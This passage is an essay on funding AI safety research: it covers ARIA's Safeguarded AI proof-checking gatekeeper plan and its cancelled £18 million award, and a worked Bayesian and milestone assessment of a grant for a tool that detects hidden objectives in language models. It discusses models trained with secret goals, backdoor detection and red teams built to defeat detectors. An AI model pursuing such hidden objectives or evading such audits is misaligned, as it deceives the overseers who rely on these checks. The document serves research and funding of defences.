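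### What a funder could have asked in 2023

A funder could not have predicted all this from the first demonstration, but the tests that changed people's minds did not depend on later discoveries. Linear probes had existed since 2016, and anyone who could train an autoencoder on a real model could also train one on a network with random weights. The table lists terms that a grant agreement might have included, though the time limit is invented.

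| Term | What the agreement could have said | What researchers later found |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect harmful requests in disguises absent from the training data | Features coped less well with new disguises |
| Baseline | A linear probe trained on the same examples | The probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 |
| Control | The same autoencoder trained on a random network | The usual scores often looked similar |
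| Stopping result | No advantage on any of three agreed tasks after 18 months | Google DeepMind lowered its priority after 17 months |

Applicants should help choose the tasks used to test their tool. Otherwise, as Marks's objection shows, supporters of a method can always say that a failed test was the wrong one. If a funder asks applicants beforehand where their tool should beat simpler methods, they can't easily object to the choice of tasks later. The funder should then check that the baseline does badly enough on those tasks to leave room for improvement.

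Some applicants will reply that their tool is meant to discover things nobody thought to look for, so no labelled task would test it fairly. This is reasonable and may be the best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders. A funder can test the claim on a model with planted behaviours by giving one group of auditors the tool and another group only chat access and a search engine for the training data. Both groups get the same amount of time, and the funder counts how many planted behaviours each finds.

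It is harder to agree on what result should end a project, because early versions of a good tool often fail. Smith and colleagues found it extremely difficult to tell which of the autoencoders' flaws were fundamental and which could be fixed. When their first results were disappointing, they identified a likely cause, too little chat data, then fixed it and ran the test again. A funder could compromise by paying for one such repair, as long as the team says in advance what it expects the repair to change.

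If the method misses the target, a funder might still support research on it as basic science, in the hope of learning how models represent concepts. The funder would then compare the proposal with other basic science, and would no longer fund the work as a safety tool.

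## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a funding stage cancelled as AI improved

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods that already existed when the first demonstrations came out. A safety tool can also be outperformed by later technology, such as next year's general-purpose AI models. In 2025, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, cancelled an £18 million award because it expected ordinary AI progress to produce much of what the award would have funded.

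### The 2024 plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 with £59 million and a plan for using powerful AI without having to trust it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's director, argued that ordinary tests could not justify trusting a model. A tester can ask only a finite number of questions, so passing the test gives little confidence about what the model will do when questioned differently. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation and quantified the remaining risk.

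Take an AI system that decides how much each power station generates. Under the plan, engineers with AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the grid, including demand, weather and equipment failures. They would then write a safety specification, such as this one (the threshold is invented):

P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing) ≤ 0.000001 per year

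A powerful AI would then produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller stays within this limit in the model. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and the operators would use the controller only if the proof passed. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

The approach relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Few people can find the two factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, no matter who suggested the numbers. In the same way, the checker can verify a proof whether or not the AI that found it is honest.

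The guarantee holds only as far as the model matches the real grid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the model, software to raise an alarm when grid readings did not fit it, and a more cautious backup controller that could take over. His target for the end of the programme was a system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

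### How ARIA divided the money

| Technical area | Job | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | A language for models, specifications and proofs, a proof checker, and interfaces for experts | £14.2 million for the software and interfaces, with separate calls for theory and social science |
| 2. Machine learning | AI that helps to write models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £1 million for planning, then £18 million for one organisation |
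| 3. Applications | Uses in fields such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials | Small first projects, then two to four full products |

The machine-learning figures come from ARIA's calls for proposals, and the £14.2 million figure comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice for applicants. Nine teams took part in the first phase of the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

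The £18 million award was about 30 percent of the whole budget, and other teams' work depended on it. The machine-learning organisation was supposed to approve the requirements for the scaffolding software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in autumn 2027.

### Choosing a machine-learning team

ARIA split its machine-learning funding into stages. In April 2025 it published the first call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which offered up to five teams a share of £1 million. One or two people from each team would spend three and a half months on a full proposal. Applicants had four pages to show that they understood the technical aims, had good technical staff or a convincing plan to hire them, and could run a secure organisation that served the public. The criteria did not include a prototype or a test result. ARIA also warned that it might not award the £18 million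 to anyone.

Howell's evidence for small first grants concerns companies that used the money to build and test something, so it gives little support to this first stage, which paid for a plan. A better plan might still have helped ARIA avoid a bad £18 million decision, which was one of its stated reasons for having two phases.

The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in June. It offered the £18 million to a single British non-profit for work in 2026 and 2027. ARIA allowed proposals up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisation, because it thought the resulting AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning.

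Applicants had to propose their own technical milestones, which ARIA and the winner would finalise at the start of the project. They also had to choose a measure for each of four objectives: modelling the world, reasoning consistently from the model, verifying safety and training controllers. They then had to establish a baseline for each measure with off-the-shelf tools. ARIA also asked them to predict how the scores would change over two years, both through their own work and through general progress in AI.

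Other funders could usefully ask that last question too. Suppose an off-the-shelf model can verify 20 percent of a set of test controllers today. A team expects to reach 70 percent by the end of the project, but expects off-the-shelf models to reach 60 percent by then. The grant would buy 10 percentage points, although the team's progress report would show a gain of 50. A fixed milestone of 55 percent would be worthless, because the team could meet it by downloading a new model. A better milestone would require the team to score 10 points higher than the best off-the-shelf model available on the day of the test.

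### Why ARIA stopped the competition

Shortly before applications were due on 1 October 2025, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible. He quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple gave this account in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

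Dalrymple's reason was that he now expected many of the abilities the £18 million team was meant to develop to arrive soon "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had found the same pattern, which had held for four or five models in a row.

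ARIA cancelled a stage before it began because people outside the programme were making so much progress, which is a different reason from the lack of progress that lets ARPA-E's managers end a project. It also helped that someone who did not run the programme suggested the cancellation, since the people who design a stage are rarely the first to propose scrapping it.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications area, for a different reason. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than open chat access. ARIA had assumed that companies might keep the riskiest models off general release, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. It let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

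### The 2026 plan

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In May 2026, her *Safeguarded AI* set out a new plan that moved the £18 million into the toolkit. She gave a second reason for the change besides faster AI progress. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, but Ammann thought they had become less likely to agree to this in time. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and failures.

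The toolkit has four parts. The theory teams are looking for one mathematical language that can describe software, physical processes, chance and neural networks together. The infrastructure is a shared database in which many AI agents can work at once, and it can reject changes that lack a valid proof. A third group designs ways for people to write specifications and review the agents' work, including the assumptions behind a proof. The fourth part, socio-technical integration, covers questions such as who decides how much risk is acceptable and how a regulator can trust a company's proof.

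Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application because AI was making attacks cheaper and DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software could withstand skilled attackers. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's new chief executive, had led HACMS. The new call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million, mostly to teams that would build and verify important software in eight-week cycles. Each team builds and verifies for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the red team's report and choosing their next target. ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million, and its funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, invites further proposals for quarterly review.

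### Whether a project can fail

Ammann proposes to measure progress by scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify. It grows when a method that worked only on simple programs also works on programs that run many tasks at once or depend on physical equipment. Scale is how close the verified work gets to real use, from a toy example to software that people maintain, update and defend against attackers.

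These are good directions but poor milestones, because neither has a unit, a threshold or a date. A team that verified a slightly larger toy program could report progress on scale. Ammann also plans to keep recalibrating what counts as ambitious. That is a reasonable response to the surprises of 2025, but if the funder and the team can both revise a target, the project cannot miss it.

The eight-week cycles are more informative. Each starts with a declared specification and a description of the attacks that the software must resist. A red team paid by ARIA watches the work throughout, and no organisation may serve as both builder and attacker. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. A component can therefore fail publicly, either because the checker rejects the proof or because the red team breaks in.

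It would be harder to tell whether a whole project had failed. ARIA's criteria for success include the realism of the assumed attacks, performance under attack, practicality and the chances of adoption, but ARIA sets no pass mark for any of them. Each team picks a new target every eight weeks, with ARIA's approval, so it could miss several in a row and still give a respectable account of what it had learned.

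A team can also pass with a specification that is too weak. A firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies the rule "never let a malformed message through", and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. Someone has to notice that the rule doesn't require the firewall to let legitimate messages through.

ARIA's own examples could be turned into stricter milestones. One is software for managing private networks built on WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. The software has to ensure that each device can reach only what the network's rules allow, even after an administrator withdraws a device's access. A milestone with invented numbers might read:

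- By the end of the third cycle, the team has a machine-checked proof that a device whose access an administrator has withdrawn cannot reach the network.
- The software manages 10,000 devices at no less than 80 percent of the speed of the usual unverified product.
- The red team has a week to get a withdrawn device back in, and does not succeed.
- If the team misses any of these, it gets one more cycle, after which ARIA stops paying.

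Scope and scale would still help in choosing the next milestone. The team might extend the proof to the compiled program (scope) or try the software on an organisation's real network (scale).

### Whether the forecast came true

Some evidence for the forecast already existed in 2025. ARIA cites a benchmark from that year in which off-the-shelf language models had to write a program for each of 12,504 specifications and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the proof language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 piece in the newsletter SoTA Letters, Ammann adds an example from real software. Developers used general-purpose AI that had no special training in proofs to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original.

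Much stronger evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes the computer checks he used to confirm both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

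Dalrymple was right about finding proofs. Little more than a year after he stopped the competition, a general AI company's model had helped settle one of the hardest problems in mathematics with a proof that a computer could check. A new non-profit that started hiring in early 2026 would have struggled to keep up.

But finding proofs was only part of the programme's work. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it. Nobody has an equally precise and accepted definition of a safe power grid. The result is therefore strong evidence about one of the four objectives, verifying safety, but little evidence about modelling the world or training controllers. In her newsletter piece, Ammann writes that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

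The forecast is difficult to score because Dalrymple did not say publicly which abilities he meant or how long "soon" was. ARIA could still test it. The teams it paid in the first phase were supposed to propose measures and off-the-shelf baselines for all four objectives, and rerunning those baselines on each new generation of models would cost very little compared with £18 million. If the scores for modelling the world had hardly improved by the end of 2027, ARIA would know that it had given up on that part too early.

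Better models also do not help create a secure non-profit with an independent board, which was the subject of up to 40 of the 50 pages. Dalrymple's reasons for stopping were about technical abilities and did not address this part of the award. The cancelled organisation was going to maintain the toolkit, so Ammann now lists its maintenance after the programme as an open question.

Cancelling an award because its result will probably arrive anyway makes sense only if the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose ARIA had thought there was an 80 percent chance that ordinary models would have the necessary abilities by the end of 2027, and a 50 percent chance that the team would succeed if they did not. The award would then have had a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent chance of producing abilities that ordinary models lacked. If that were worth £1 billion, the award would have been worth £100 million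 in expectation, far more than its cost. ARIA thought the toolkit was a better use of the money. This is a reasonable judgement, but the toolkit has not yet produced the results needed to test it.

### What the stop cost applicants

The first phase funded one or two people per team for three and a half months, which comes to between 17.5 and 35 person-months of work if five teams took part. The teams still lost the chance to win the award they were preparing for.

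Other teams could enter the second phase without any first-phase money. If ten of them had each spent two person-months on a proposal, at £8,000 a month, the wasted labour would come to £160,000. These numbers are guesses, but applicants did need a long proposal and the £3.6 million in pledges, and ARIA encouraged them to collect letters from people who would join if they won. A team that has asked donors and future colleagues for such commitments may find it harder to ask again.

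ARIA had warned that nobody might win, but it linked this warning to its confidence in the applicants. Applicants had less reason to expect ARIA to decide that the work itself was no longer worth funding. Once Dalrymple thought this decision likely, though, stopping before the deadline was better for applicants than letting them finish their proposals, holding interviews in November and then rejecting everyone.

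A funder in a fast-moving field could reduce the harm from a cancellation by stating in the call what would cause it to cancel. For example, it could promise to cancel if an off-the-shelf model scores above 60 percent on a named test a month before the deadline, and to pay a fixed fee for any draft already under way. Applicants could then follow the scores themselves. Some of their work may also be reusable, since ARIA allowed applicants to publish their governance answers.

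### Which tools gain from better models

An AI model specially trained to find proofs becomes less useful as general models improve, so economists would call it a substitute for them. A proof checker is a complement, meaning that it becomes more useful as general models improve, because people need it more when AI systems produce more proofs. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models on the open-source toolkit, which would make the models better at using it.

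But ARIA's toolkit is vulnerable to the same problem. Ammann begins her plan by observing that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and much of the toolkit is software. She also argues that existing proof systems were designed for people and need rebuilding for AI agents, yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used one of those systems, Lean. One proof in pure mathematics doesn't show that Lean is good enough for power grids, where models have to include chance and physical processes. But Lean with a strong general AI model is now the obvious baseline to compare the toolkit against.

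A funder can test whether a tool is a substitute or a complement by trying it with an older and a newer model. The table shows invented results for two tools on the same 100 tasks.

| Set-up | Tasks solved with last year's model | Tasks solved with this year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 | 70 |
| Model with tool A, which suggests proof steps | 50 | 72 |
| Model with tool B, which locates the error in a failed proof | 35 | 85 |

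Last year tool A looked much better because it added 20 solved tasks and tool B added only 5. With the newer model, tool A adds 2 and tool B adds 15. A funder who had seen only last year's results would probably have chosen the wrong tool.

The test is cheap enough to run before a first grant, but it requires that the older model still be available. Two models are too few to show a trend, so the funder should repeat the test whenever a new generation appears. The tasks also have to be hard enough that the newer model often fails without help. For a tool meant to help people review an AI system's work, the funder should count the errors reviewers catch per hour, because the number of solved tasks would not show the benefit.

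AI progress can make tools that examine AI models less effective without replacing them. TrojAI's weight analysis became less accurate on larger models, although no general-purpose model had replaced it. Funders should therefore compare a detector's lead over the baseline on older and newer target models. A shrinking lead might be a reason to stop funding that detector, but backdoors would still need to be found, so the money could go to another method.

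## A worked assessment of one proposal, with numbers

Suppose four researchers ask a foundation for $1 million over 18 months to develop a tool that detects hidden objectives in language models. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it, such as favouring one country's interests whenever it gives policy advice. The tool analyses a model's internal activity and produces a short list of goals the model may have. As a demonstration, the team trained three models, each with a different hidden objective, and the tool identified the right one all three times.

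Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, has asked for work like this. Its call for ways to detect or reduce deceptive behaviour in language models ran until May 2026 and offered budgets of $300,000 to $1 million. The funder wants tools that outperform baselines lacking access to a model's internal numbers, and says that signs of progress "may unlock a significantly larger investment".

### What the demonstration leaves open

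The first of the proposal's six claims is that the tool works in the makers' demonstration. This is probably true, and an outside engineer could check it in a day or two by rerunning the code. The engineer should also run the tool on the same three models as they were before the secret training. If the tool lists objectives for those models too, the demonstration is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that control tests on random networks weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. The length of the list also matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues let their AI agent name ten candidate behaviours and counted a success if any of them was right, which is much easier than being right with a single guess.

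The foundation has no evidence about how the tool performs on unseen models. Even if the three models had been new to the tool, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent. They were not new, so the true rate could be even lower. The foundation should ask for a blind holdout test like the one TrojAI ran, with plain chat as the baseline. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a similar plan for a competition in which one side must find deceptive behaviour it does not know about in advance.

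The secret models should have acquired their objectives in different ways, because a tester who built only the easy kind would overrate the tool. In *AuditBench*, tools averaged 51.3 percent success on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

Testers also can't easily be sure that a test model has an objective. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model may have learned a reflex without trying to make Alice believe anything, and a tool that finds reflexes might miss a goal that a model plans around. The tester can reduce this problem by trying each model in unfamiliar situations first. A model that really favours one country should do so in kinds of advice that its training never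 covered.

The third claim, about newer models and opponents, has no support yet, which is normal for a prototype. The foundation should ask the applicants to budget for testing the tool on models released after the grant starts, including some that a red team has trained to defeat it.

The team supports its fourth claim, that someone will use the tool, with letters in which two AI companies call it "promising". Such letters take little effort to write. A named auditor's agreement to spend two weeks with the tool would be better evidence. The team should also budget for making the output readable, since Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of some of their tools in several stages before an agent could use it.

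The applicants say that the tool will make AI safer but don't name a decision it would change. They should name one, such as which models auditors will examine for an extra week.

The last claim is that nobody would build the tool without the grant. One criterion in the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for AI safety proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is whether a market or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Such a failure is doubtful here, because AI companies have their own reasons to audit models, and Anthropic staff helped build *AuditBench*. The foundation should ask the two companies whether they are working on something similar, and ask the applicants what other offers they have.

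### From 10 percent to 62 percent

Suppose that 10 percent of tools like this one work, meaning that they find hidden objectives in other people's models clearly more often than plain chat does. Nobody has measured this base rate. Suppose also that 90 percent of working tools pass a demonstration like the team's, and that 50 percent of tools that don't work also pass, because their makers choose which models to test them on.

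Out of 1,000 such tools, 100 work and 900 do not. The demonstration is passed by 90 of the working tools and 450 of the others. A tool that passes therefore has a 90/540 chance of working, or about 17 percent.

Suppose the remaining 540 tools then take a holdout test that 80 percent of working tools and 10 percent of tools that don't work pass. 72 working tools and 45 that don't work pass, so the chance that a tool works rises to 72/117, or about 62 percent, if it passes and drops to about 4 percent if it fails.

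Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after a test = odds before it × (share of working tools that pass / share of failing tools that pass)

The starting odds are 1 to 9. The demonstration multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the holdout test by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which brings them to 1.6 to 1, or 62 percent. The formula can also be used to decide how to improve a test. Cutting the share of non-working tools that pass the holdout test from 10 to 5 percent would raise its multiplier from 8 to 16, while passing every working tool would raise it only to 10.

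The 80 and 10 percent figures are assumptions, but a test with 24 secret models could come close to them. If the pass mark were 12 out of 24, a tool that matched plain chat's 35.5 percent success rate in *AuditBench* would pass about 10 percent of the time, and one that matched the best tool's 58 percent would pass about 84 percent of the time. This calculation treats the models as independent trials, so each needs a different objective. The tester should run plain chat on the new models before setting the pass mark, because they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

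### If the two tests share a weakness

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tests err independently. This means that among tools that don't work, those that passed the demonstration are no more likely than the others to pass the holdout test, and that the same is true among tools that work. This could easily be false. If the tester trains the secret models the same way the team trained its own, a tool that picks up traces of the training method could pass both tests without detecting any objective.

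Doctors have the same problem when they use two tests for one infection. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the results are dependent, the accuracy of the second test varies with the result of the first. In the worst case for the foundation, every failing tool that can pass the holdout test also passed the demonstration. Then 90 failing tools pass both instead of 45, and the 62 percent falls to 72/162, or 44 percent.

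A funder that later estimates these rates from its own grants will have a related problem, because it will have run holdout tests only on tools with successful demonstrations. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* reports that accuracy estimates that ignore this kind of selection are generally biased. Running the holdout test on a few tools with poor demonstrations would help.

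### Paying all at once or in stages

Suppose that a working tool is worth $5 million to the foundation and a failing one is worth nothing. If the foundation pays the full $1 million after the demonstration, its expected gain is:

(1/6 × $5 million) − $1 million = −$0.17 million

Alternatively, it can pay $100,000 for a pilot, half to the team and half to an independent tester, and the other $900,000 only if the tool passes the holdout test. The chance that the tool works and passes is 1/6 × 0.8, or 13.3 percent. The chance that it fails to work but passes anyway is 5/6 × 0.1, or 8.3 percent. The foundation therefore makes the second payment 21.7 percent of the time, and its expected gain is:

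(0.133 × $5 million) − $0.1 million − (0.217 × $0.9 million) = +$0.37 million

The proposal has the same team, tool and budget as before, but it is now a good bet instead of a losing one. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a more extreme example. A project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose an experiment has a 10 percent chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10 percent. After a good result, the project is worth $890 on average, so an investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for the experiment. By the same reasoning, the foundation's pilot would be worth up to about $470,000.

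The pilot's value depends on how well its test separates working tools from failing ones. If failing tools pass as often as working ones, the probability that the tool works is still 17 percent after a pass, and the foundation has wasted its $100,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the pilot stops paying for itself once about 60 percent of failing tools pass.

The gain also disappears if the delay cuts a working tool's value below about $2.2 million, perhaps because AI companies settle on their auditing methods before the tool is ready. It disappears too if the chance that others will build the tool anyway is more than about 56 percent, since the grant then adds less than 44 percent of the $5 million. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because of a risk like this. In either case the foundation should refuse the proposal, because paying everything at once also loses money.

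Paying at once is better only if a working tool is worth more than about $21 million. The holdout test wrongly rejects one in five working tools, and above that value, those rejections cost more than the test saves on failures.

Staging also creates a risk for the team, which may pass the test only to find that the foundation can no longer fund the next stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this risk is greatest for the most innovative start-ups. A 30 percent chance that the foundation cannot make the second payment would also reduce its own expected gain from $0.37 million to $0.23 million. A foundation whose wealth depends on AI companies' shares should therefore set aside the $900,000 when it pays for the pilot.

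The base rate is the shakiest of the inputs, so it is worth repeating the calculation with half and twice the assumed figure.

| Base rate | After the demonstration | After passing the holdout test | Gain if paid at once | Gain with a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 43% | −$0.57 million | +$0.10 million |
| 10% | 17% | 62% | −$0.17 million | +$0.37 million |
| 20% | 31% | 78% | +$0.55 million | +$0.86 million |

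The pilot is the better choice in all three rows, and it breaks even at a base rate of about 3 percent. The foundation can therefore decide on a pilot without knowing whether the true base rate is 5 percent or 20 percent.

### Marking down the $5 million

The value of a working tool deserves more suspicion. Suppose the $5 million comes from a single reviewer, and the foundation picked this proposal because the estimate was the highest of the round. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this form of the winner's curse. The following formula corrects for it by pulling the estimate towards the average:

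corrected value = average + [true variance / (true variance + noise variance)] × (estimate − average)

The true variance measures how much working tools really differ in value, and the noise variance measures how far reviewers' estimates stray from the truth. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, the average is 1, the true variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3. An estimate of 5 then becomes:

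1 + [1 / (1 + 3)] × (5 − 1) = 2

The pilot needs a value of about $2.2 million to break even. At $2 million, it loses about $28,000 on average.

Noise three times as large as the true differences is ordinary in grant review. It means that a quarter of the variance in single reviewers' scores comes from the applications themselves. At the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, this share was between 18 and 29 percent. The true noise could be larger, since reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave the companies they funded and the eventual returns.

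Additional independent reviews would make the estimate more reliable. If four reviewers give an average of $5 million, the noise variance falls to 3/4 and the corrected value is about $3.3 million, so the pilot gains about $0.14 million. The three new estimates will probably be lower than the first, but an average of $3.1 million is enough to break even. They might cost a few thousand dollars, so before paying for the pilot, the foundation should get them from people who haven't seen the first estimate. It shouldn't expect specialists to agree, because Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15 percent more disagreement in reviews by subject experts.

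The formula can also change which proposal ranks higher. Suppose reviewers value a second tool at only $3 million but can judge it much more accurately, with a noise variance of 1/3. Its corrected value is $2.5 million, more than the first tool's $2 million.

A funder can estimate the noise from reviewers' disagreements, but to estimate the true variance it needs to know how past projects turned out. Large companies have such data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction of this type used at Meta, where experiments selected for launch tend to have exaggerated results. A foundation with 20 past grants will have to guess the true variance, and should try several values.

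The formula works best when values follow a bell curve, which start-up returns do not. Kerr and colleagues report that the 6 percent of venture-backed companies that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total returns. If safety tools are similar, the formula undervalues the rare tool that is worth $50 million. The foundation could allow for this if a reviewer can explain, in terms a colleague can check, why this tool would be so much more valuable than others.

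### The milestone table

Suppose the new estimates average $4 million, or about $2.7 million after correction with the formula. The pilot is then only just worth funding, and the grant agreement could include this table. Work starts on 1 February 2027.

| Result | Test | Who runs it | Date | What ends the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool names the right objective in the three demonstration models and none in the versions without secret training | Rerun of the team's code | An engineer from outside the team | 28 February 2027 | The results differ, and the team cannot explain why within two weeks |
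| It finds at least 12 of 24 hidden objectives | One blind run on each of 24 secret models, built with at least two training methods | The independent tester who built them | 31 May 2027 | It finds fewer than 12 |
| It finds at least 5 more of 24 objectives than plain chat does | Models released after May 2027, half of them trained to defeat the tool | A red team that knows how the tool works | 31 December 2027 | It misses the target, and misses again on new models after one repair |
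| Auditors find more objectives with the tool than without it | Two groups of auditors with equal time | An outside organisation, with its own staff | 30 June 2028 | No organisation has agreed to a trial by 31 March 2028 |

The foundation pays $100,000 at the start, $400,000 after the second result, $300,000 after the third and $200,000 once an organisation has agreed to the trial. The earlier calculation assumed a single payment of $900,000, so it left out the money that the later stopping points could save.

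The tester may have to change the 12 in the second row after running plain chat on the secret models, but must make any change before anyone runs the tool. The team also has to say in advance how long its lists will be, because a list of 30 goals would include many of the objectives by luck.

A funder needs a way to make itself act on the last column. According to the National Academies, the law that governs ARPA-E gives its programme directors the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. A foundation could similarly require the grantmaker to recommend stopping whenever a team misses a target, and let a colleague who did not choose the project decide.

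Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E staff changed projects more readily in response to poor performance than to strong performance. The foundation could also respond to strong performance by offering the next payment early if the tool finds 20 of the 24 objectives in May, since making the team wait would bring little benefit.

Schmidt Sciences requires progress reports and meetings but says the meetings "are not evaluative". Researchers will talk more openly about a failing method to someone who isn't grading them. The foundation can keep that advantage by holding such meetings and basing payments only on the tests.

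### A $10,000 grant

Most of this assessment would be excessive for a $10,000 grant. If each AI safety grantmaker allocates roughly $20 million a year and works 1,800 hours, that is about $11,000 an hour, so a grant of this size warrants about an hour of a grantmaker's time. An independent holdout test would cost several times as much as the grant.

The foundation can ask the team for one result, the tool's score on the 56 public *AuditBench* models alongside the score from plain chat. Like TrojAI's public models, these are suitable only for a first check, but they are much better than three of the team's own models.

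Such a grant can also help with the larger decision. Suppose the value is again $5 million, and that 90 percent of working tools and 40 percent of failing ones would pass the public test, independently of the other tests. If the foundation spends $10,000 on this test first and pays for the pilot only after a pass, its expected gain rises from $0.37 million to about $0.40 million, after subtracting the cost of the test.

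### Exploratory research

If the team instead had no tool, only an idea about how models might represent goals, nobody could write a sensible pass mark for the second row of the table. A funder who insists on one will mostly attract projects that are easy to test. This seems to have happened in venture capital. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that when early experiments became cheaper, investors moved towards ideas whose prospects become clear quickly, and the share of complex technologies fell.

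Reviewing a project partway through can also discourage risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The riskiest tenth were 4 to 11 percentage points less likely to win renewal than the safest tenth, depending on the measure of risk. Among renewed grants, patents cited work from the riskier ones more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict with risky work, though some of the penalty may be deserved.

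Some evidence supports a more patient approach. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for years at a time and tolerates early failure. MIT News reports that scientists funded by the institute produced twice as many papers in the top 5 percent by citations as winners of early-career prizes who had NIH grants. The study used comparison groups with similar achievements, but the institute may still have picked more promising people.

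For exploratory work, the foundation could replace the pass mark with a question to be answered by a set date. For example, it might pay $150,000 for a year of work to find out whether the same goal produces similar internal activity in models trained in different ways. A clear no would count as a success and could lead to another grant. The foundation would end the funding if the team had not run the experiment, or if no possible result would have counted against the idea.

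It can also give more weight to one enthusiastic expert. In their paper on individual discretion, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's programme directors tended to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed, with no significant loss in short-term performance. That is weak support, because funders don't back risky ideas for their short-term performance. The discount for high estimates still applies, and noise is probably largest here.

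### A tool whose failure would give false assurance

The assessment so far assumes that the foundation loses only the grant if the tool fails. The harm could be greater if a company plans to release any model that the tool does not flag. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective, and the tool finds 58 percent of such objectives and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. If the tool does not flag the model, the chance of a hidden objective falls only to about 5 percent. That reduction is useful, but it does not justify skipping other checks.

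If the tool doesn't work at all, the chance stays at about 10 percent, and the company may still skip the other checks. In the staged plan, a tool that doesn't work passes the holdout test 8.3 percent of the time. At that rate, the expected gain of $0.37 million disappears if the harm from relying on such a tool averages more than about $4.5 million, which is not a large amount for a company with millions of users.

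A stricter holdout test lowers this risk. With 40 secret models and a pass mark of 21, about 2 percent of tools that don't work would pass, along with about 80 percent of those that do. The foundation could then accept an average harm of up to about $26 million, if the larger test cost no more. The chance that a passing tool works would rise from 62 to 89 percent.

The tester's models all have planted objectives, no matter how many the tester builds. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. In their paper on deception detectors, Smith and colleagues write that people need evidence that a detector works before they respond to its alarms with costly steps such as pausing a release. People need at least as much evidence before they treat the lack of an alarm as proof of safety.

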